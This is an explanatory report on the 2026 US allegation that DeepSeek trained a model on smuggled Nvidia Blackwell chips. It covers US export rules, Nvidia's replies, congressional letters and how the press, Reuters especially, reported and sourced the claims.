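# Responses to the US Allegation That DeepSeek Trained a Model on Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips

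## The chips, the US export rules and the parties

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official alleged that it had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, the most advanced AI chips from the American company Nvidia. US rules barred those chips from China. Reuters reported the allegation in *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Over the following months, the Chinese government, Nvidia, DeepSeek, the US Commerce Department and members of Congress either responded to it or chose not to.

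The allegation combines three claims, each harder to prove than the one before: that Nvidia chips reached China illegally, that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips there, and that DeepSeek trained this particular model on them. Prosecutors can prove that chips were smuggled into China without showing who ended up with them. Finding Blackwell chips in a DeepSeek building would not show which model was trained on them.

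### What the chips do

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers. To train it, engineers feed it examples, measure its errors and adjust the numbers to reduce those errors, many millions of times. Almost all of this is simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small processors. A single chip is far too slow to train a large model, so companies connect thousands of them in a cluster.

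A chip's usefulness in a cluster depends on how fast it does arithmetic, reads its own memory, and exchanges data with other chips. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference (running a finished model), according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress that argues against such sales. US regulators measure arithmetic speed as "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved.

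The H800 and the H200 both belong to Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second. The H200, from 2024, has the same processor as the standard H100 but better memory. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* lists the H200's TPP as 15,840, compared with 12,032 for the Ascend 910C, the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei.

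Estimates of Blackwell's advantage over the H200 vary widely. Nvidia has advertised a thirtyfold gain in inference, while the Institute for Progress put the advantage at about 1.5 times for training and between near parity and five times for inference. The institute's figures measure performance per dollar, though news reports repeated them as differences in speed. At that ratio, a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster of Blackwells by spending about 50% more on H200s. As of December 2025, the institute knew of no published model trained on Blackwells, so the chip in the February allegation was still new to model training.

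### How a US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, keeps a list of controlled items and decides on licences. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the law covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether by Americans or foreigners. It also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, so being made in Taiwan does not exempt a chip.

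A chip commonly described as "banned" from China can be exported there only with a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. The less strict alternative is case-by-case review.

In addition to these controls on goods, BIS keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. Anyone sending controlled American goods to a listed organisation needs a licence. One of the list's well-known gaps is that it covers only the units it names. In 2020, for example, Huawei sold its Honor business to a state-backed consortium, and BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology. The list makes little difference for Blackwell chips, since the country-wide control applies to every Chinese buyer, but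 it is relevant here because of a proposal to add DeepSeek.

A controlled chip found in China may be there legally, if the buyer acquired it before the control existed or under a licence. Otherwise, the offender could be a distributor who lied to Nvidia, a company in a third country that re-exported the chip, or a licensed Chinese customer who passed it on. The manufacturer may be blameless, because although BIS expects exporters to look out for warning signs, their liability for what happens later depends on what they knew. Washington had licensed no Blackwell sales to China, so a Blackwell cluster there would strongly suggest that someone broke the law, but would not show who.

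In early 2026, US controls let Chinese firms rent American chips through cloud services but not own and operate them, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations. If DeepSeek had trained its model on rented Blackwells in Malaysia, for example, the legal question would have been quite different from the one raised by a data centre in Inner Mongolia. BIS narrowed this route only in November 2026, when it introduced a licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing, the equivalent of about 760 H200s. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also made "contestable" assertions in that rule about the legality of earlier arrangements.

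### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licences

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned exports to China of Nvidia's A100, H100 and comparable chips. The rule covered only chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the link between chips. Within months Nvidia had the H800, whose slower link put it under the second threshold. American officials had expected a redesign to take years, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. For about a year Chinese companies bought the H800 legally and in bulk, and had little reason to smuggle anything better. BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by rewriting the thresholds around total processing performance and performance density, and Nvidia responded with the much weaker H20.

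Donald Trump's second administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, then let them resume that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. On 11 August Trump suggested that he might also allow a reduced Blackwell, telling reporters, "take 30 per cent to 50 per cent off of it" (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump opens door to sales of version of Nvidia's next-gen AI chips*, 2025). By early November he had changed course, telling CBS that no one outside the United States would get "the most advanced" chips (Reuters, carried by MyJoyOnline). He did not rule out a weaker version, but his administration declined to approve the B30A, the candidate then under discussion.

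On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% going to the US government, and that the deal excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. A source told Reuters that officials saw this as a compromise between selling China the latest chips and selling it none, which they thought would leave the market to Huawei (*US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025).

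BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports from the United States to China of the H200 and similar or weaker chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on these conditions:

- The chip must score below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already be on sale in the United States.
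- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- The total processing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment, on American soil.
- Military, intelligence and weapons uses are off limits, and organisations on the Entity List may neither take part in the sale nor use the chips remotely.
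- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and name any remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

Everything outside those limits stayed under the presumption of denial. So did re-exports: a reseller in Singapore gained nothing from the new rule.

The testing requirement also brings Taiwanese-made chips into the United States, where the government can collect its 25% as an import tariff. It is unsettled whether this is lawful. The 2018 act forbids fees "in connection with" export licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision on the fee ban.

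| Chip | Position under US rules on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell | No lawful route to China: licence required, refusal presumed |
| H200 | Licence required; BIS considers each application on its merits |
| H800 | Chinese buyers could lawfully hold units bought before the October 2023 change; new exports need a licence |

David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House hearing the day after the Reuters report that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Washington eventually cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

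### The dispute over sales

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that selling advanced chips to China weakens the incentive of Huawei and other Chinese rivals to catch up. They reasoned that Chinese companies must buy local chips if they are cut off from Nvidia, and that their money and engineering effort improve those chips. Huang had already called the controls "a failure" on these grounds (Oelofse, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made a related case for the January rule, arguing that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS press release).

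Some evidence supports their view. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS concluded that the controls, which it supports, can at best slow such efforts.

Opponents reply that American sales would add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese chips, because Huawei cannot make enough to meet demand. McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, estimated that even on generous assumptions Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to require purchases of domestic chips whatever Washington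 did, so that Chinese chipmakers would keep their customers. These estimates seriously weaken the claim that Huawei was about to fill the gap. They do less to weaken Huang's argument about what Chinese firms might build over a decade with a captive home market.

In January 2026 Chinese customs officers told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. A policy of keeping China dependent on American chips works only if China is willing to buy them, and Sacks himself acknowledged that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). When China earlier refused the H20, McGuire thought the refusal was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get something better.

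The other fear is that the chips will help China's military. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* reported that Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that month that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". He thought the ban on military use was nearly unenforceable because of China's policy of merging civilian and military technology. The dispute did not follow party lines neatly. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, warned that America could lose its lead if sales were unrestricted, but he defended the rule's safeguards when Democrats criticized them. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed to a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

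McGuire thought the Blackwell allegation showed that companies willing to break export controls would not honour conditions on military use either.

### DeepSeek and distillation

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer Capital Management in 2015 to trade using machine learning. By mid-2022, before the first US controls, the fund had acquired more than 10,000 A100s. Liang set up DeepSeek as a subsidiary of the fund in 2023. Its R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, came close to the best American systems of a few months earlier, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day as investors questioned whether AI needed so many expensive chips. In its paper on V3, a model from the month before R1, DeepSeek named the H800 as the training chip. CSIS judged the company's technical advances genuine and noted that American researchers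 had reproduced some of them.

The official who made the Blackwell allegation said DeepSeek had probably also relied on distillation of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to one AI model, usually a stronger one, and trains another model to produce similar answers. Reuters loosely described the technique as having an older model evaluate the quality of a newer model's answers. That is closer to grading, a separate method that developers sometimes combine with distillation.

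Distillation requires access to another company's model, which a developer can get through an ordinary paid account. It can reduce the computing needed to train a new model, but the training still requires chips. DeepSeek could therefore have distilled American models or trained on Blackwell chips without doing both.

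## The first smuggling report and Nvidia's denial, December 2025 and January 2026

The technology news site The Information reported on 10 December 2025 that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, almost eleven weeks before the official made the same claim in February 2026. The article, *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, appeared two days after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Nvidia responded with a short statement that many outlets called a denial, although Nvidia had disputed only one part of the story.

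### What The Information reported

The Information reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek had been developing its next major model with several thousand Blackwell chips. These people said the chips first went to data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them, and that smugglers then dismantled the servers and brought the equipment into China in pieces. Server makers had inspected the installations before they were dismantled, according to the summary in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to The Edge Singapore's version of the story.

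Six anonymous sources are a lot for one story, but "knowledge of the matter" could describe an engineer who worked on the cluster or a trader who had heard about it. Several of the six could also have been repeating the same original account.

The Information's story made all three of the claims at issue: that the chips were shipped illegally, that DeepSeek had them, and that it used them for a particular model. The story was least definite about the third, because "developing" a model includes trial runs and experiments as well as the final training run. Laboratories count these separately. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, gives the cost of the official training run and excludes all earlier research. A company could experiment on Blackwells and do the final run on older chips.

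DeepSeek had reasons to want Blackwells. The chips contain circuits that speed up sparse attention, a technique that saves computing by having a model use only part of the preceding text, and DeepSeek was already using it, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that DeepSeek had tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers for its new model, found the results inadequate and switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training (The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*). This provides some corroboration, though the Journal's insiders were also anonymous and may have overlapped with the original six. It also suggests that DeepSeek used a mixture of hardware, consistent with what The Information's sources said in August 2025,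 that the company would train some models on Huawei chips.

### What Nvidia disputed

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* printed Nvidia's two-sentence reply in full. Nvidia said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of "phantom datacenters" being "constructed to deceive us and our OEM partners", then taken apart, smuggled and rebuilt "somewhere else". (OEMs, or original equipment manufacturers, build Nvidia's chips into servers.) Nvidia added that "such smuggling seems far-fetched" but that "we pursue any tip we receive".

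The opening words concern only what Nvidia knew. Nvidia says its chips have no hardware tracking, so it would not automatically learn that a server had moved after installation. Its not having seen any smuggling is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. "Substantiation" is also a high bar, and six anonymous accounts in a news story would probably not meet it.

The reference to phantom data centres narrows Nvidia's reply further, because it covers only sites built to deceive Nvidia. It doesn't cover a genuine operator who later sold servers to a smuggler, or a distributor who diverted chips before they were installed. The reply did address the allegation, since The Information's sources had alleged a scheme much like the one Nvidia described. But even if Nvidia was right about the method, DeepSeek could still have had the chips.

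"Far-fetched" means unlikely, and "such" limits that judgement to the same method. Nvidia's closing promise to pursue tips leaves open the possibility that one might prove true. The promise also depends on someone else coming forward, as the company did not say that it would check servers already sold to data centres in the region.

| Claim | The Information's sources | Nvidia's reply |
|---|---|---|
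| Nvidia chips reached China illegally | Yes, in dismantled servers | No evidence of this method; other methods not addressed |
| DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in China | Yes, several thousand | Not addressed |
| DeepSeek trained this model on them | It was developing the model with them | Not addressed |

Nvidia did not mention DeepSeek, Blackwell or China. This does not prove that it was hiding something, since a manufacturer that cannot see where its chips are cannot honestly guarantee that a particular company has none. But Nvidia could have said that it had no evidence of Blackwells at DeepSeek, which would have been just as cautious and would have answered the main allegation.

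Nvidia responded just after the US government had publicized a large smuggling case. On 8 December, prosecutors announced in the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The $160 million network, which Gregory Meeks later raised in the House, operated between October 2024 and May 2025. Its members falsified shipping papers, and Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The chips were Hopper models rather than Blackwells, the smugglers did not use sham data centres, and prosecutors did not name DeepSeek. The case does not contradict what Nvidia said, but it makes it hard to regard large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's server chips in general as far-fetched.

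### How the press reported the reply

CNBC (2025) wrote that Nvidia had "refuted" the report, but Nvidia had offered no proof that the report was wrong. Even "denied" would have been too strong, because the report was about DeepSeek's chips and Nvidia had commented only on a smuggling method.

Other outlets made the same error in their headlines but were accurate in the text. KrASIA's *Nvidia denies DeepSeek chip smuggling* (2025) explained that the company had found no verified evidence of smuggling. Alleyne (2025), in *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*, also used the word "denies" but described the original report as unverified. The least accurate headline was *Nvidia says China's DeepSeek is not using its Blackwell chips*, from TelecomLive, a small trade site that had rewritten the CNBC story. Nvidia had not said this, as the quotation below the headline showed.

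Gizmodo was more accurate, calling the reply "a very specific denial" and spelling out the chain of events that Nvidia said it had not heard about. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg also reported the reply accurately, saying that Nvidia had no evidence of the phantom data centres and would follow up reports of smuggling.

### The "tall tales" of May 2025

Nvidia had responded similarly to an earlier smuggling claim. On 30 April 2025 the American AI company Anthropic published *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which called for tighter export controls and more money to enforce them. Anthropic wrote that China had sophisticated smuggling operations, with documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. It said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs with live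 lobsters.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* that an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed Anthropic's claims of smuggling involving lobsters and baby bumps. The spokesperson said American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic stood by its position and pointed again to the "well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes".

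Nvidia had a fair point about the anecdotes. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's chips have been smuggled to China through live lobsters* noted that the unusual incidents it had covered mostly involved consumer PC hardware, which is much smaller than an AI server. But Nvidia's response did not address the more serious claim about shell companies, and by then the network Hsu later admitted belonging to had been exporting Nvidia chips for months.

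In both replies, Nvidia singled out the most colourful smuggling method and cast doubt on it. In May it dismissed the stories as made up and attacked the company that had told them. Its December reply was milder, saying only that the scheme seemed unlikely and promising to look into tips.

Nvidia and Anthropic both had a commercial interest in the May dispute. Tighter export controls could cost Nvidia sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. At that stage, Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek had made their progress with chips obtained before the controls took effect, and it did not accuse DeepSeek of smuggling.

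### Software that could locate a chip

In the same week as The Information's article, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately but not yet released it, according to The Standard's version of the report, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

The software estimates a chip's location from the time the chip takes to exchange messages with servers run by Nvidia. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative because network congestion also delays messages. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the result would be about as precise as other internet-based location services. Blackwell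 chips were to get the feature first because they have better support for attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration.

In its own announcement of the software that December, Nvidia presented it as a way for data centre operators to monitor power use, temperature and faults, and did not mention smuggling or export controls. Installation would be optional, and the software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Nvidia added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, "kill switches" or "backdoors". It later released the software for free as Fleet Intelligence, again describing it as a monitoring service.

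Pressure from two governments may help explain this reticence. The White House and members of both parties in Congress wanted location checks to prevent smuggling. China's cybersecurity regulator had responded to those calls by summoning Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors. Advertising the product in the US as an anti-smuggling device would have made it difficult to sell in China.

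TechSpot pointed out at the time that a smuggler will not install voluntary software, which limits its use as a check on smuggling. The software could be more useful if Nvidia or the US government required data centres in third countries to run it. A cluster that suddenly stopped reporting would then give Nvidia the kind of tip it said it had not received. In December 2025, neither Nvidia nor the government had announced such a requirement.

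### Moolenaar's first letter

Congress took up the story within two days. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. On 12 December he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to question the decision to allow H200 sales.

Most of the letter (House Select Committee on China, 2025) is about Huawei. White House officials had reportedly been impressed that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system with Blackwell chips. Moolenaar replied that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips to do this, and that key parts of those chips came from Taiwan and South Korea. He argued that China was therefore still far behind in total computing power and that the United States should not help it catch up.

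Moolenaar mentioned DeepSeek in one sentence near the end, writing that reports on 10 December had "revealed" that the company was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips" to continue training its models. His footnote cites Bloomberg's summary, not the original article. The original article relied on six anonymous people, and two days after it appeared, Moolenaar presented their account as fact without any new evidence.

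Moolenaar used the story to argue that export controls were working, since they were driving China to "increasingly desperate illicit procurement". Alleyne wrote that the same report showed physical export controls had failed. Both could be partly right, because controls can make chips scarce and expensive for most Chinese companies while a well-connected one still gets several thousand. Which effect matters more depends on how many chips got through, and that cannot be determined from one report about one company.

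He asked Lutnick only for a briefing by 15 January on the evidence behind the H200 decision, not for an investigation of DeepSeek. Neither Nellis's Reuters report on the letter nor the House Select Committee on China's press release mentioned the sentence about DeepSeek. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### The letter on Nvidia's technical help

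Moolenaar's second letter to Lutnick, dated 28 January 2026, was mainly about DeepSeek but did not mention Blackwell or the December report. The House Select Committee on China (2026) had obtained documents from Nvidia about its work with DeepSeek. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's technical staff had helped DeepSeek train models much more efficiently on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally in China until October 2023.

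Moolenaar quoted Nvidia's internal reporting that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the training would take about 57 days of continuous work. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the training would have cost $5.576 million. Moolenaar wrote that American developers typically need more GPU hours for leading models, but he gave no figure for comparison.

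DeepSeek had already published both the number and the sentence, word for word, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024. The report also used the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" to describe DeepSeek's own work, whereas Moolenaar quoted it as a description of Nvidia's contribution. Nvidia employees may have copied these passages from the paper, so the quotations do not show what Nvidia did. The committee may have better evidence in the documents it did not quote. According to Moolenaar, Nvidia said the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve Nvidia's products, which implies some cooperation.

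Moolenaar also wrote that the help had improved R1, although the training figure is for V3, the earlier model that DeepSeek built R1 on. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) repeated the reference to R1.

Moolenaar conceded in the letter that when Nvidia worked with DeepSeek, DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist and "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". Reuters reported that the documents dated from 2024. Moolenaar's evidence of military use was more recent. He cited a March 2025 brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, for reports that institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), including military hospitals and mobilization planning units, had begun to use DeepSeek models.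 He also cited an October 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group, which drew on Chinese military procurement records.

Moolenaar used the concession to argue that if Nvidia could not tell that a customer would end up helping the Chinese military, its certificates that H200s would not serve military users would be worth little. This is a reasonable objection to relying on exporters' promises, but DeepSeek is an imperfect example because anyone can download its models, including an army that has never dealt with the company. The PLA's use of a model does not show that the PLA had access to the chips that trained it.

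Moolenaar asked the department for stricter guidance on military users of the H200 and for rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. He wanted the H200 conditions enforced rigorously, even if that effectively ended the sales. He requested a briefing by 13 February.

### How Nvidia and the embassy replied in January

Nvidia told reporters that China already made enough chips of its own for every military use, "with millions to spare". It said it would make no more sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology than for the American military to use Chinese technology. AFP's *US lawmakers say Nvidia AI tech 'powering China's military'* (2026) included Nvidia's statement that "the administration's critics are unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". Nvidia argued that America should want its companies to compete for the business of "vetted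 and approved" commercial customers.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical* observed that none of this directly addressed the allegation of technical help. Nvidia did not deny that its engineers had worked with DeepSeek or dispute the account of the documents. Its argument also did not rebut Moolenaar's main point, because he had described DeepSeek as a customer that looked legitimate at the time. A military that does not need American chips may still use an AI model trained on them if the model is free and good enough.

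The Chinese embassy in Washington replied in even more general terms. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, said China had always objected to stretching the idea of national security too far and to attempts to "politicize trade and tech issues", according to the Reuters report in The Standard. He hoped the United States would take "concrete actions to keep global industrial and supply chains stable". Liu did not address Nvidia's help to DeepSeek or the military's use of its models. The embassy took a similar approach to the Blackwell allegation in February. Neither the Commerce Department nor DeepSeek, which Reuters contacted outside business hours in China, immediately responded.

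## The Reuters report of 23 February 2026 and who declined to answer

Less than four weeks after Moolenaar's second letter, Reuters reporters Steve Holland and Alexandra Alper published a more serious allegation about DeepSeek. They attributed it to "a senior Trump administration official" without giving the official's name or department. The official spoke on 23 February about a model that DeepSeek had not yet released, so no outsider could examine it.

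### What the official alleged

*DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (Reuters, 2026) reports without qualification the official's main claim, that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official was less sure about the location, saying that the chips were "likely" part of a cluster at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official also said that DeepSeek had "likely" distilled American models, and Reuters noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar accusations. The official added that the US believed DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips before releasing the model.

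These differences are weak evidence of how confident the official was in each claim, because nearly all the wording is the reporters' own. The only full remark they quoted from the official was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China", which describes US policy and does not mention DeepSeek. The official may have stated the training claim more cautiously than the report does, or the location more confidently.

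Two days later, a different team of reporters repeated the allegation, with some of the claims changed, in Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), a story about DeepSeek's next major model, V4.

| Subject | Report of 23 February | Report of 25 February |
|---|---|---|
| Training on Blackwells | Stated without a hedge | Stated without a hedge |
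| Location | Likely DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia | A cluster in mainland China |
| Technical indicators | The US believes DeepSeek will remove them | DeepSeek "may seek to" remove them |
| Distillation | Likely | Not mentioned |
| Huawei | Not mentioned | DeepSeek plans to say it trained the model on Huawei chips |
| Legality | "Could represent" a violation | "Appears to violate" US rules |

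Reuters did not explain the changes. The official may have become less certain about the indicators, or the second team may have paraphrased the same remarks differently. The claim about Huawei is the most useful addition because anyone could later compare it with what DeepSeek published.

The official did not describe the technical indicators. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* described a possible example. Engineers fill a new model with starting values before training it, and traces of those values can survive in the finished model. Will DePue, who wrote the analysis, recovered such traces from models that anyone can download and searched for the hardware settings that would reproduce them. The settings that matched V4-Flash, a version of V4, were Blackwell's, and DePue confirmed the match on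 a physical chip. He wrote that this supports, but does not prove, the inference that the model was also trained on Blackwells. If he is right, DeepSeek left at least one indicator in place, possibly because it did not know about it.

### What the official would not say

The official declined to say how the US government had obtained its information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters also did not report the number of chips.

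The Information's sources had been much more specific in December, describing several thousand Blackwells and a smuggling route through third countries. According to Tom's Hardware, they also said that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to Nvidia's more powerful 72-chip systems because the smaller machines were easier to move secretly. Several thousand chips would fill several hundred eight-chip servers. The official neither supported nor contradicted any of this, so the February report could not settle whether Nvidia had been right in December to doubt that smugglers were using sham data centres.

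The official also declined to comment on how the news would affect the decision on whether DeepSeek could buy H200s, a narrower question than whether the H200 policy as a whole would survive. This left open the possibility that Washington would license DeepSeek to buy H200s, even though the official had just accused it of training on banned chips.

### How Reuters revised the story

Outlets carried different versions of the Reuters story as it was updated. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, carried an early version that included no outside reactions and described the news as "not previously reported". No official had previously been reported making the allegation, but The Information had published most of its substance in December. A middle version, carried by Arab News, kept the phrase and added a comment from Saif Khan, a former White House official. The fullest version added Chris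 McGuire's reaction and credited The Information in its last paragraph.

The credit was overdue, but in the same revision Reuters described its own news in stronger terms, changing "The news, not previously reported" to "U.S. government confirmation of DeepSeek obtaining the chips". Nothing else in the update explains the word "confirmation". Reuters had not added a second official, a document or a named agency, and the official still would not say where the information came from.

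The last paragraph was also less precise than the rest of the story. In it, Reuters wrote that the government had confirmed the chips' use in "DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia-based facility", although in the second paragraph it had written only that they were "likely" there. Reuters also wrote that, according to The Information, DeepSeek "had smuggled" the chips. Bloomberg summarized The Information's article as reporting that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips, without saying who had smuggled them. The difference matters legally because a company that receives smuggled goods may not have organized the smuggling.

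### What one unnamed official can confirm

According to Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the agency publishes news from a single anonymous source only "in exceptional cases". The source must be trusted and have direct knowledge, and the story needs special authorization. Reporters must also weigh the source's track record, position and motive. An older edition of the handbook (Reuters, 2008) included the sentence "Anonymous sources are the weakest sources", which the current text omits.

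If Reuters followed its rules, its editors knew who the official was and thought that person was in a position to know. A senior official may have seen intelligence that no engineer or chip trader could have given The Information. But readers cannot weigh the official's motive. The administration had just allowed H200 sales over the objections of many in Congress, and the article does not indicate where the official stood in that dispute.

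The larger difficulty is that nobody outside the government could tell whether the official's information was independent of The Information's December story. The official's statement would strongly corroborate that story if US agencies had intercepted messages or had their own informant at DeepSeek, but it would add very little if they had relied on the article or its sources.

On balance, the statement makes it more likely that DeepSeek had Blackwells in China. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained this model on them. Establishing that would take someone inside the company, internal records or evidence in the model itself. Reuters had an allegation from a well-placed person who offered no public evidence, so "confirmation" is too strong a word.

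### "Declined to comment" and "did not respond"

Only the Chinese embassy in Washington sent Reuters a statement, which discussed US policy in general terms. Nvidia declined to comment, and the Commerce Department and DeepSeek did not respond.

A company that declines to comment has received the question and refused to answer it on the record. A business reporter at Fortune (2014) wrote that "no comment" is "neither confirmation nor denial" and is useful to a reporter only as a sign that the inquiry arrived. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted the Daily Beast reporter Justin Baragona as saying that it also implies some contact between the company and the reporter, if only off the record. A source can use such contact to dispute facts before publication. Nvidia may have spoken privately to Reuters, but there is no evidence that it did.

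When someone does not respond at all, even less is clear, because they may not have read the message or may have decided to ignore it. Not responding has become very common. Oliver Darcy, who wrote CNN's daily newsletter on the media industry, told CJR he found it strange how often communications companies ignored him.

The early version of the Reuters story said that the Commerce Department and DeepSeek "did not immediately respond", and later versions dropped "immediately". But a Kenyan news site was carrying the fullest version by 9:04 a.m. local time on 24 February, just after 1 a.m. in Washington and 2 p.m. in China. Unless Reuters had contacted them well before it published, the department had less than one working day to answer and DeepSeek had little more than a morning.

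Many readers are still suspicious when a source declines to comment. In a US survey described in Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Journalism must retire 'no comment' phrase*, 39% of the audience thought "no comment" meant the source was hiding something. News organizations try not to encourage this inference. The older Reuters handbook advised against writing that someone "failed" to comment, because the verb can imply a judgement. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best practice* advises against "refused" because nobody has a duty to speak to the press.

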